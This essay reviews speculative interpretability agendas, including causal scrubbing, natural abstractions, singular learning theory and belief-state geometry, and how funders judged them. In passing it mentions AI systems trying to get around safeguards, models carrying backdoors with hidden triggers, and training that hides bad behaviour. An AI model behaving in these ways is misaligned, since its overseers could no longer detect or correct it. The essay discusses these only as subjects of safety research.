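Suppose a small network decides whether the brackets in a string are balanced. A researcher thinks that one part checks whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, that another checks whether a closing bracket ever comes too early, and that the output combines the two answers. Causal scrubbing tests this as follows:

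1. Draw the network as a graph of computations and the explanation as a smaller graph, and match each step of the explanation to a part of the network.
2. Choose a string from the data and work backwards from the network's output.
3. For each part that matters according to the explanation, choose another string that gives the same answer at that step. For the counting part, this could be any string with the same answer to the question of whether the numbers are equal. Compute the part's activations from the new string, and treat the parts that feed into it in the same way.
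4. For each part that should not matter, use its activations from a random string.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat for many strings, and compare the average error with the original network's.

Suppose the original network has an average error of 0.1, and replacing all its activations at random raises the error to 0.7. If the scrubbed network has an error of 0.25, the explanation recovers 0.45 of the 0.6 difference, or 75%.

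Redwood tried the method on a bracket checker like this one and on induction heads in a small language model. In both cases, the simplest explanations did not account for a substantial part of the performance, and the researchers accounted for more of it by adding detail. The induction head result was a useful warning because the simple explanation was already well known and seemed convincing.

However, adding detail does not always improve an explanation. One that treats every activation as important will score 100%, because the test then has nothing to change, but it only copies the network. Redwood also acknowledged that a false explanation could pass, for instance if two mistakes cancelled out. A high score was therefore much weaker evidence for an explanation than a low score was against it.

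In 2023 Redwood moved its main effort to AI control, which looks for safeguards that would work even if an AI system tried to get around them. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later thought that explaining networks from their smallest parts would probably fail. His doubt applies to the whole approach and does not imply that causal scrubbing was faulty, since it exposed incomplete explanations as Redwood had designed it to do.

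In its first year, causal scrubbing would have scored well on every part of tractability. It had a precise definition, a number to compute, small networks to try it on and a clear way for an explanation to fail. This correctly suggested that Redwood could finish the next step, but it was little evidence that the method would work on larger networks. The algorithm only checks explanations, so for a large model someone still has to come up with one that is much simpler than the network and accounts for nearly all of its performance. A funder who saw how well the test worked could easily have overlooked how much harder it would be to find such an explanation.

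### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's agenda began with a claim more about the world than about networks. To predict how a container of gas will affect something far away, a person needs its temperature and pressure, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world can be summarized this way, that human concepts mostly correspond to these summaries, and that very different minds, including AI systems, will learn the same concepts. If so, researchers could look inside a network for concepts that people already understand, and perhaps direct an AI system towards things people care about.

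In 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, but most of the work that followed was theoretical. One result, the telephone theorem, concerns information that passes through a long chain of stages, as in the children's game of whispering a message down a line. In the limit, each piece of information either survives perfectly or disappears. This helps explain why only a few facts about a system matter far away from it. It does not show that a neural network will learn those facts or store them in a form anyone can find.

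Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this kind of objection in a March 2023 critique. They separated the hypothesis into claims and compared each with the theorems meant to support it. The theorems did not establish that different minds would converge on the same abstractions, and some applied only in idealised limits. They also wanted more precise definitions, more experiments, closer engagement with existing research and a clearer account of how the theory would help with alignment. Most of their objections concerned what nobody had yet defined, proved or tested, and they did not conclude that the hypothesis was false.

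Wentworth and David Lorell later developed a much more exact idea, the natural latent. A latent is a variable that helps explain observations but isn't observed directly. Suppose someone flips a coin with an unknown bias 2,000 times and divides the results into two batches of 1,000. The bias is a latent with two properties. Anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the second batch by looking at the first, and either batch alone is enough to estimate it, typically to within about 1.6 percentage points. A latent with both properties, at least approximately, is natural.

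The definition leads to a theorem about translating between two AI systems that make the same predictions about the flips but use different internal variables. If the first system's variable is natural, and the second system's variable also accounts for everything the two batches have in common, then the second variable must contain nearly all the information in the first. Someone could therefore translate from the second system's concept to the first's. The theorem allows for approximations, which any use on real data requires.

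This answered part of the critique, since researchers now had a defined object and could prove things about it within months. But the theorem assumes that both systems make the same predictions and that a natural latent exists. Experiments would have to test whether either assumption is roughly true of a person and a large language model thinking about "honesty", and the mathematics does not identify which activations to examine.

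In 2021 "abstraction" had no settled definition, and no particular result from a trained network would have made Wentworth give up the hypothesis. A careful reader could have seen both problems at the time and rightly expected slow progress towards a usable tool. But the ideas did not stay vague, because natural latents turned the main intuition into something other people could check. For a funder, the better question in the first year was probably whether Wentworth could produce a definition and one non-trivial theorem about it. A few months' work on that would have been cheap, and the result would have been fairly easy to judge.

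## Whether the mathematics fits real networks: singular learning theory

Developmental interpretability began with more finished mathematics than ARC or Wentworth had. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators had spent about 20 years building singular learning theory (SLT), and even the critics discussed below accept its theorems. In 2023, nobody knew whether theorems about an ideal learner with unlimited data also describe the networks people train.

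### The local learning coefficient

Some changes to a neural network's parameters leave its predictions the same, whereas textbook statistics usually assumes that any change to a model's parameters alters its predictions. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*, and the right output is always 0. The network is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is 0. If only *a* is 0, *b* can vary freely. If both are 0, either one can change as long as the other stays at 0. Mathematicians call models with this kind of freedom singular, and some solutions have more of it than others.

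SLT measures the slack with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. Some weight settings near the trained ones have a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) within a small amount ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, with a best value of 0. If the loss is *w*², it stays below 0.0001 for any *w* between −0.01 and 0.01, a range with a width of 0.02. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The two widths shrink at different rates:

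| | Loss *w*² | Loss *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Width at ε = 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Width at ε = 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A lower λ means that the weights can move further without raising the loss much. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds 0 to λ. Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who first proposed using SLT for alignment, gave an example in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss is the sum of the squares of ten weights, λ is 5, and if it involves only eight of them, λ is 4. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of two weights with a loss of (*u* + *v*)², where λ is only 1/2 because opposite changes to the weights cancel out.

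Exact values of λ are hard to find. Murfet recalled that working out λ for a single model used to take one PhD student and some serious algebraic geometry. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) was still establishing how large λ could be in fairly simple networks.

Researchers therefore estimate it, usually with a formula that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) sets out. They draw random settings near the trained weights, favouring those with low loss, and average the extra loss. They multiply this average by the number that controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. If that number is 1,000, the average extra loss is 0.0005 for *w*² and 0.00025 for *w*⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4. For a real network, the draws come from training steps with added noise. Murfet was at first "extremely pessimistic" that anyone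 would ever do this for a model with 100 million parameters.

### Why learning might happen in jumps

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It gives every setting a probability and revises the probabilities as it sees more examples. Watanabe's free-energy formula describes where the probability ends up. For a group of settings around one solution, with average loss *L* after *n* examples, the free energy is

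*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

and the group's total probability is proportional to e^(−*F*). The learner therefore favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Between two equally accurate solutions, the one with the lower λ wins, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

Suppose solution A is simple but slightly inaccurate, with a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 15. After 5,000 examples, *F* is about 593 for A and 628 for B, so the learner strongly favors A. After 20,000, *F* is about 2,250 for A and 2,149 for B, so it favors B. The switch is fairly abrupt. The odds go from 100 to 1 for A at 8,600 examples to 100 to 1 for B at 9,640. The theory's users call this a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics.

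Developmental interpretability is a bet that important structures inside a network form in transitions like this one. If they do, researchers could track λ during training, notice when something new forms, and study it then instead of separating it from everything else in the finished network. The founders hoped this would lead to evaluations that stop dangerous abilities and values from developing.

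The formula doesn't by itself justify that hope, for two reasons. First, it leaves out smaller terms, which could blur or hide a jump when data are limited. Second, it describes a Bayesian learner that sees more and more examples, whereas companies train a network by repeatedly adjusting a single set of weights. Murfet told Filan that nobody had rigorously justified moving from one to the other, so the move was a guess that experiments could check.

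### The 2023 proposal

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and Murfet asked for funding on Manifund to spend six months assessing whether the agenda was viable. They planned to finish analyzing phase transitions in the toy model of superposition and do the same for induction heads. Then they would look for transitions in other networks whose mechanisms researchers already understood, and compare what formed at each transition with the mechanisms in the finished network. This comparison was the best part of the plan because its answer would not depend on SLT.

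Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* reports that four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave a total of $143,200. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and was also one of Timaeus's advisers by the time the team launched it that October. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, both respected alignment researchers, endorsed the agenda too. But they lead mathematically ambitious agendas of their own, so their support is weaker evidence of how the plan would have looked to a sceptic.

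A regrantor could have seen that the agenda had most of what makes one tractable. λ has an exact definition, Murfet's group was developing a way to estimate it, and the toy models were small enough that work on them could finish in months. But the team did not specify a result that would show it was wrong. It planned to look for signs of the "presence or absence" of transitions, so a negative result was possible in principle. However, it expected to gather enough evidence to "confirm" that the agenda was viable, and did not say how many absences would make it stop. It also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

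The founders were more open about the agenda's weaknesses once they had funding. In the October launch post, Timaeus wrote that the strongest criticism it knew was that nobody could yet say how common phase transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment. In the comments, Murfet said the agenda could fail if the large transitions were obvious without new mathematics and the ones that matter for safety were too small to find with a reasonable amount of computing power. This would have made a good stopping condition. For example, the team could have picked ten mechanisms that researchers already understood and agreed to stop unless λ changed noticeably as at least three of them formed.

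A larger grant followed within months, but accounts of its size differ. Richardson says the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $500,000, and Manifund (2026) says $455,000. The list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) shows $426,000 through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. These add up to $455,400, so $500,000 is a loose rounding. The list also shows a separate $20,000 for the organisers of an SLT summit.

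### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, attended a workshop on SLT in June 2023 and published a detailed criticism about six months later, too late for the regrantors to read. *My criticism of singular learning theory* (Skalse, 2023) mainly disputes the claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalise, meaning do well on data they were not trained on.

Skalse starts from a puzzle that both sides accept. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new images. Such networks can often fit randomly assigned labels too. Yet training tends to find a solution that works on new images.

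SLT's supporters seemed to argue that a Bayesian learner with enough data ends up at solutions with low λ, that those solutions are simple, and that simple solutions generalise. Skalse attacks the second claim with an artificial learning machine that has 15 parameters and produces polynomials. The coefficient of *x*⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of *x*³ is the product of two, and so on up to the constant term, which is the product of five. Given the single point (1, 1) to fit, a sensible learner should predict 1 everywhere. Skalse argues that this machine will settle on *x*⁴ instead, because that solution leaves more parameters free to move and so has the lowest λ.

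The example needs repair. Murfet was not sure which solution had the lower λ, and an exact calculation gives λ = 5/2 for all five candidates (1, *x*, *x*², *x*³ and *x*⁴) when each is taken in turn as the truth. Only a weaker logarithmic term favours *x*⁴. But Murfet granted that some machine would behave as Skalse described, and it is easy to build one. Suppose a machine outputs *ax*⁴ + *b*³. To produce *x*⁴ it needs *b* = 0, where the loss grows only as *b*⁶, so λ is 1/2 + 1/6, or 2/3. To produce the constant 1 it needs *b* = 1, where the loss grows as an ordinary square, and λ is 1. This machine therefore favours the more complicated answer, which shows that slack and simplicity go together only if the machine is built in a way that links them.

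Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to SLT, called the polynomial machine pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed about neural networks, but objected that the link between λ and simplicity is an extra assumption, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs SLT to explain generalisation.

Skalse also calls the theory's result on generalisation a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it only guarantees good performance relative to assumptions already built into the machine. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the data, the starting probabilities and the way parameters produce predictions, so the theory does take the machine's design into account. The theory also predicts that the expected error will be above the best possible by about λ/*n*, which is 0.0015 for a λ of 15 and 10,000 examples.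 This is a good reply to the charge that SLT tells us nothing about generalisation, but it doesn't explain why neural networks have a low λ on the kinds of data people care about.

Another objection is that many of the theorems concern unlimited data, where older theory already guarantees that well-behaved learners generalise. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data is enough, and that the free-energy formula had worked with surprisingly little data in the toy model of superposition. Skalse also doubted that the most singular points would dominate if the loss has sharp corners. For example, if the loss is the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|, the settings with zero loss form a cross. A random walk will visit the centre more often than any other single point, but it will spend most of its time elsewhere. Many real networks have such corners because their neurons output zero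 whenever their total input is negative.

SLT treats training as Bayesian learning. Skalse, though a critic of the theory, did not mind this, since experiments suggested that the two give similar results. Murfet, who defends the theory, thought the gap was probably more serious.

By the end they agreed on most of the substance. Murfet distinguished how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, which SLT nearly explains, from why neural networks in particular do so, which it does not explain. Murfet had met people who believed that SLT had settled the second question, and accepted that some introductory posts had encouraged this belief. Murfet now saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges. Skalse thought it might well help there, and perhaps with grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its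 training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) has since addressed that problem.

The criticism was therefore largely right about generalisation but did little to weaken the proposal, which was about phase transitions. It should have lowered the confidence of anyone who had backed the agenda because SLT seemed to explain deep learning, but not of those who had backed it because testing whether λ reveals hidden changes would take few resources.

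### From toy models to language models

The results that Timaeus and its collaborators reported in 2024 came from networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | Very few | λ changed at transitions the researchers had also analysed mathematically |
| Transformer trained on linear regression | 50,000 | Learning went through distinct stages |
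| Small language model | 3 million | Four or five stages, mostly hard to see in the loss |
| Deep linear networks | Up to 100 million | Estimates of λ were close to the exact values |
| GPT-2 Small | 160 million | Preliminary signs of similar stages |

The deep linear networks are the strongest evidence that the estimates can be right. They only multiply by one table of weights after another, without the extra operation that lets ordinary neurons respond in more complicated ways. This simplicity allowed the mathematician Miki Aoyagi to derive their exact λ, but it also limits the evidence. Murfet told Filan that "we have basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate in language models, and that the absolute values are most likely wrong, though he had more faith in changes in λ.

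The small language model is more relevant to the agenda's purpose. Its stages matched what it was learning from the text, such as which words tend to follow each other and, later, how to continue a pattern seen earlier. Researchers could see some of this in the loss once they knew where to look, but Murfet said trying to find the stages from the loss alone would have felt like reading tea leaves. Later work measured λ for individual attention heads, which move information between words. The heads gradually took on different roles, and some induction heads specialised partly in computer code.

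In its February 2024 report, Timaeus said that it had validated the basic premises of the agenda. It also began calling the changes in larger networks developmental stages instead of phase transitions, because they were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The agenda would have failed a test that required sudden transitions in language models, but passed one that required λ to reveal changes that are hard to see in the loss. The 2023 proposal can reasonably be read as setting out to test either, so it would have helped to write down the test in the proposal.

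The grant also deserves less credit for these results than the dates suggest. Timaeus acknowledged that its collaborators had mostly or entirely finished the first two papers, on estimating λ and on the toy model, before the organisation launched. The February report does not mention the promised step of sorting the weights at each transition into those that drive the change and those that respond to it.

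The next experiment tested the free-energy formula. Researchers trained transformers to read a few examples of a linear rule and predict the next answer. A transformer can do this by memorising the rules that appear in training or by learning a general method that works for any rule. With few training rules it memorised them, and with many it learned the general method. With a number in between, it first learned the general method and then switched to memorising. Estimates of λ offered an explanation. Memorising was more accurate on the training rules but also more complex, and its λ grew with the number of rules until the added complexity outweighed the gain in accuracy. This is the same trade-off as between solutions A and B. Other researchers had already noticed the switch, so SLT explained a known fact here instead of predicting a new one, which counts for less on Lakatos's test of a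 progressing programme.

Looking back on 2024, Timaeus reported that it could now estimate λ in models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". A few hundred random draws often gave consistent results even for large models. This is an engineering achievement, since many people would have expected models with more parameters to need more draws. But consistent estimates can still be biased, and nobody has an exact λ for a language model to compare them with.

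### What the measurements mean in large networks

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later post by someone who has also worked on estimating λ, accepts the experiments but questions whether SLT explains them. The theorems describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. The post argues that large networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the theorems might not apply without an exponentially large amount of data.

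Very small imperfections can also change the theoretical value of λ. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*². As long as the learner can only distinguish losses well above 0.00000001, the first term dominates and λ looks like 1/4. With more data, the second term dominates and λ becomes 1/2. A Bayesian learner can distinguish losses down to about 1/*n*, so it would need more than 100 million examples to detect this change. With less data than that, the useful measurement is 1/4, although the theorem about unlimited data gives 1/2.

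According to the post, SLT fails even as an approximation in two cases. In the first, a network learns to add on a clock face. A different theory, which treats the neurons as random draws from a shared distribution, predicts the network's free energy well, and the leading term of that prediction does not come from any singular point. In the second, a weight matrix is factored into two smaller ones. SLT gives a clean answer if some patterns in the matrix are strong and the rest have a strength of exactly zero. In real networks the strengths tend to decrease gradually, and a prediction that treats the weak ones as zero gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

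The measurements can still be useful. The post praises several of Timaeus's results and suggests describing them in the language of physics, as measurements of how a system responds to being disturbed. On this view, the agenda might succeed even if the theory that inspired it describes few real networks. A funder should therefore ask for evidence that λ is informative, because the truth of Watanabe's theorems doesn't establish that.

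Ji and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, produced evidence of that kind in November 2026. Other researchers had already applied λ and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion, but nobody had compared the results with an independently identified mechanism. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved training checkpoints, closes nested brackets correctly. They first identified which parts of the model did the task by intervening on them, for instance by setting a part's output to zero. Then they measured how sharply the loss rose around the weights of all 144 attention heads and other components.

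Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with the standard way of estimating λ at this scale. With the usual settings, the random draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the trained model. When the researchers kept the draws close enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the settings they had chosen. They had to design a different measurement that stayed where the predictions were preserved.

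When a component became more important to the task between two checkpoints, the loss around its weights also tended to become steeper. The median correlation was 0.51, and the relationship also appeared on a second set of inputs. This supports the agenda's central idea that geometry and mechanism are connected. But much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and this steepness is the Fisher information, which researchers have long used to measure parameter importance without SLT. A count closer to λ did carry information specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket circuit.

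The task was also modest. Pythia-1B learned it gradually and, with four types of bracket, got only 59.5% of the closing brackets right, so a skill that appears suddenly might give a clearer result. Even so, the experiment is close to the comparison with known mechanisms that the 2023 proposal promised, and another group ran it on a much larger model. A regrantor who had asked for this comparison in advance, with the Fisher information as the baseline, would have received a mixed result.

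### Four projects and what became of them

In 2024 Timaeus returned to Manifund to ask for $670,000 over eight months. In its proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it told donors that the first grant had established the agenda's viability and that λ was ready for models with billions of parameters. The new money would pay for applications to safety.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, supported the project but said he did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. He was also sceptical of this kind of theory, because elegant approximations such as the neural tangent kernel, an earlier theory of very wide networks, had explained less than people hoped. He was mainly betting that the team was good and would change direction if it reached a dead end. He disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that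 Hoogland worked from FAR AI's office space.

The project raised $80,680, about 12% of the target. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026) reports what happened to each of the four proposals:

| Proposed | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| An evaluation based on understanding a model instead of only testing its behaviour | Timaeus worked on it but did not publish it. Some ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity* |
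| A way to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger | Timaeus did not build one. Someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
| A study of whether training favours simple changes that hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | The ideas became a position paper. Applied work continued in *Patterning* |
| A study of jailbreaks that use very long prompts | Timaeus did not do it, but studied related questions elsewhere |

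Timaeus did not deliver any of the four as proposed. It received an eighth of the money, which partly excuses this, but other grants kept the organisation running, and by early 2025 it had about $2.5 million for the year. The close-out also lists changing priorities as a reason. Timaeus had put the evaluation first and expected to finish it by the end of March 2025, but then lost interest, partly because other researchers had independently taken up some of the same ideas.

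Changing plans is normal in research, and the backdoor result suggests that at least one of the proposed directions was sound. But someone else's success with a related method is weaker evidence for the agenda than a detector based on λ would have been. The close-out also includes no comparison with simpler methods. In early 2025, Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The close-out mentions papers and continuing research, but no such improvement.

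It is still an unusually useful record. Few grantees report, a year after their funding runs out, what they did not do, and a donor who reads it can judge Timaeus's next promises more accurately.

### A 53-fold return

Timaeus raised far more from other funders. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two Open Philanthropy grants from January 2025 totalling $1,557,000. Manifund lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and the $1.5 million may be those two grants combined. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

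Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) appeals for more money by treating this history as if Timaeus had been a startup and the regrantors its first investors. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would make the regrantors' $143,000 worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

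The estimated return depends heavily on how much credit Timaeus deserves for Resolution. Manifund assumes 20%, which it presents as conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The return would be 133-fold at 50% and 13-fold at 5%, and the grant pays for the whole regranting programme only if the share is at least 14%. Manifund also assumes that a charity "sells" the same share of itself each year however much it raises.

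A more basic problem is that a later grant to a charity is a cost, whereas a startup's investors are eventually paid from what customers spend. A bigger later grant makes the original decision look better on this measure whether or not the research works. If SLT turned out to be a dead end, the return would still be 53-fold, even though the field would have lost more money and more years of work than if Timaeus had stayed small.

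Later funding can still be evidence if the later funders judge the results for themselves, but the regrantors' endorsements probably helped Timaeus get the Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised the money anyway, in which case the regrantors only let it start several months sooner. That may have been well worth $143,200, but it is much less than creating a quarter of the organisation's value.

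The result of a technical test would not depend on how much money Timaeus raised. One test is whether estimates of λ match the exact values. They did in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, but nobody yet knows whether they do in language models. Another is whether λ shows when a known mechanism forms, and whether it does so better than the loss or the Fisher information. Results from Timaeus's small language model were encouraging on the first question, and results from Pythia-1B were mixed on the second. The test most relevant to safety would be to hide backdoors in some models and not others, then check whether a tool based on λ finds more of them than the simplest existing detector with the same number of false alarms. Timaeus proposed building such a tool in 2024, and a funder could still ask for that comparison.

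## What a result in a toy model shows

Speculative agendas often start on small, artificial cases where researchers can check the answer. Timaeus began with a toy model, ARC with small mathematical cases, and Redwood with a bracket checker. Anyone deciding whether to back such an agenda has to judge how much success on a case like this should raise their confidence that the method will work on large models.

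Success on a toy model should raise confidence in a method least when the method's designers built the answer into the model, because they know what they are looking for and can adjust the settings until it appears. Suppose a funder thinks a method has a 20% chance of working on language models. Methods that will work pass the toy test 95% of the time, and methods that won't work still pass 70% of the time. A pass then raises the funder's estimate only to 25%, but a failure lowers it to 4%, so toy tests of this kind are better for rejecting methods than for choosing them.

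A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if it would have been unlikely to succeed were the theory wrong. Suppose we think a theory has a 20% chance of being correct, and that a correct theory would pass a test 80% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. A pass then raises the theory's chance of being correct to 67%. But that figure applies only to the theory's claims about the toy model tested, which may not hold for other networks.

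The most direct evidence that a method transfers is that it still works on a larger or more realistic network. A larger network isn't necessarily more realistic, because researchers can give a nine-billion-parameter model a completely artificial task.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Computational mechanics is a theory of what an observer has to keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step. An observer who knows how the machine works but starts watching at a random moment has to infer its state from the digits:

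| Digits seen | Chance that a 0 is next | Chance that a 1 is next | Chance that the random digit is next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a belief state, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states. The update rule is *η*′ = *ηT*/*s*, where *η* is the old belief and *η*′ is the new one. For each pair of states, *T* gives the probability that the machine prints the observed digit and moves from the first state to the second. Dividing by *s*, the sum of the entries in *ηT*, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

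In every row except the second, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But in the last row the observer also knows that the two digits after it will be 0 and 1. Someone who wants to predict the whole sequence therefore has to remember more than a forecast of the next digit.

A belief about which of three states a machine is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The machine above produces only a few such points. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a noisier process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. No letter reveals the state with certainty. Each letter moves all possible beliefs into a smaller triangle inside the original, and the next letter shrinks them again. After ten letters there are 59,049 possible sequences, and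 the beliefs they lead to trace out a fractal, a pattern made of smaller and smaller copies of itself.

The team predicted that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would contain this fractal if it learned to predict Mess3. They trained a small one, recorded the 64 activations in its last layer after each letter, and calculated the correct belief at each point. They then used linear regression to find the flat surface in the 64-dimensional space that best matched those beliefs. Projected onto that surface, the activations formed the fractal.

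Regression can produce a pattern that isn't there, so the team checked for this. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data, the fractal also appeared in the other 80%. When they paired the beliefs with the wrong inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

The fractal is still weaker evidence than it looks. In Mess3, simple linear arithmetic converts the chances of each next letter into the belief, and a network trained to predict the next letter has to learn those chances anyway. A less striking experiment was more informative. It used a process that generates two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the activations closely matched distances between the beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect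 match) but poorly matched distances between the next-digit forecasts (0.31), so the network had kept information that it did not need for the next digit.

This time the pattern was missing from the last layer, and Shai and colleagues found it only by combining the activations of all the layers. That is compatible with the theory, since the last layer only has to produce the next digit. But a prediction that allows the pattern to be in any layer, or spread across several, is easier to confirm than one that specifies the layer.

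The theory also leaves out how a network arrives at its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a second, quite different fractal partway through transformers trained on Mess3. It comes from attention, which roughly approximates the correct update by adding up contributions from past letters that fade with distance. The researchers worked this out after seeing the unexpected fractal, so it is an explanation rather than a successful prediction.

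In mid-2024 a funder could reasonably have trusted the theory for small networks trained on data from a known hidden process. It was much less clear whether the theory would hold for ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in the 2024 experiment determined the whole toy language, while nobody can write English as a set of such processes.

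### Belief states in ordinary language models

The theory has since passed a test on much larger networks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied six publicly available language models with up to nine billion parameters. The team included Adam Shai and Paul Riechers of Simplex, a research organisation that applies computational mechanics to neural networks. Nobody had trained these models on hidden processes. The researchers gave them prompts of 20,000 letters, such as F, Q and V, generated by 40 such processes, 30 of which the team had designed for the study.

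The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear formula could recover the correct belief from the activations of the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The R² for shuffled or random beliefs was extremely low. The team also substituted an unrelated belief in the part of the activations that seemed to hold the belief, and the forecasts became much worse. The same kinds of intervention left the forecasts about as good as before when the belief was kept correct.

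This is much better evidence of transfer than a result from another small transformer would have been, but only the networks had become more realistic. The text was still a string of letters from a process the researchers knew exactly. They had also selected processes the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models track beliefs in general. The smallest model did worse, and on 10 of the 20 processes in two of the four families, its forecasts were no better than those of a predictor that uses only the previous letter.

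Balcells and colleagues also found that the models' activations usually contained enough information for better forecasts than the models produced, so the models apparently did not use some of what they had computed. Typical forecasts from Qwen3.5-9B, the main example, were only as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters.

With natural text, researchers have to search for belief states without knowing the hidden process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can arise for other reasons, for instance when several features divide up a region between them. Only one group passed both a test of whether the supposed belief predicted anything and a test of whether changing it affected the model. Two years after the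 fractal result, there is still little evidence that language models track beliefs in ordinary text.

### The Local Interaction Basis

In May 2024, the same month as the fractal result, researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a method that did fairly well on toy tasks but failed on language models. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If so, the features might look tangled only because researchers are describing the activations in the wrong coordinates. The team tested this idea before superposition, the obvious alternative, because superposition would have required a more complicated method.

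The method looks for a better angle in three steps:

1. Find the directions in which a layer's activations vary, and discard the rest.
2. Measure how a small change in each remaining direction would affect the next layer.
3. Rotate the directions so that each one affects as few things as possible, and discard those with no effect.

The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that does only the first step.

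One toy task was addition modulo 113, where the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Across five networks, PCA kept about 14 irrelevant directions in the middle layer, while the new method kept three. The new method also needed fewer connections between directions across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the following layer in only three. Its features were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The paper's main diagram shows the simplest of the five networks, which the team said was cherry-picked.

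The other toy task was to classify small images. The method needed fewer connections in every layer of every network, and it isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. Correcting the network's activations along this direction raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the researchers understood what the direction did.

The team then tried the method on GPT-2 Small and a language model with a million parameters. It needed somewhat fewer connections than PCA in some layers, but most of its features were no easier to understand than PCA's. In GPT-2 Small, the clearest features tracked a word's position in the text, and PCA found those too. The team concluded that the method failed to achieve its goal on language models, and suspected that its assumption about the number of features was wrong.

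The toy tasks could hardly have exposed this mistake. A network that adds numbers needs only a few features, and these networks had 128 dimensions to store them in. A language model probably has to keep track of far more things than it has dimensions. A funder who hears that a method worked on a toy task should therefore ask whether the task includes the difficulty most likely to make it fail later.

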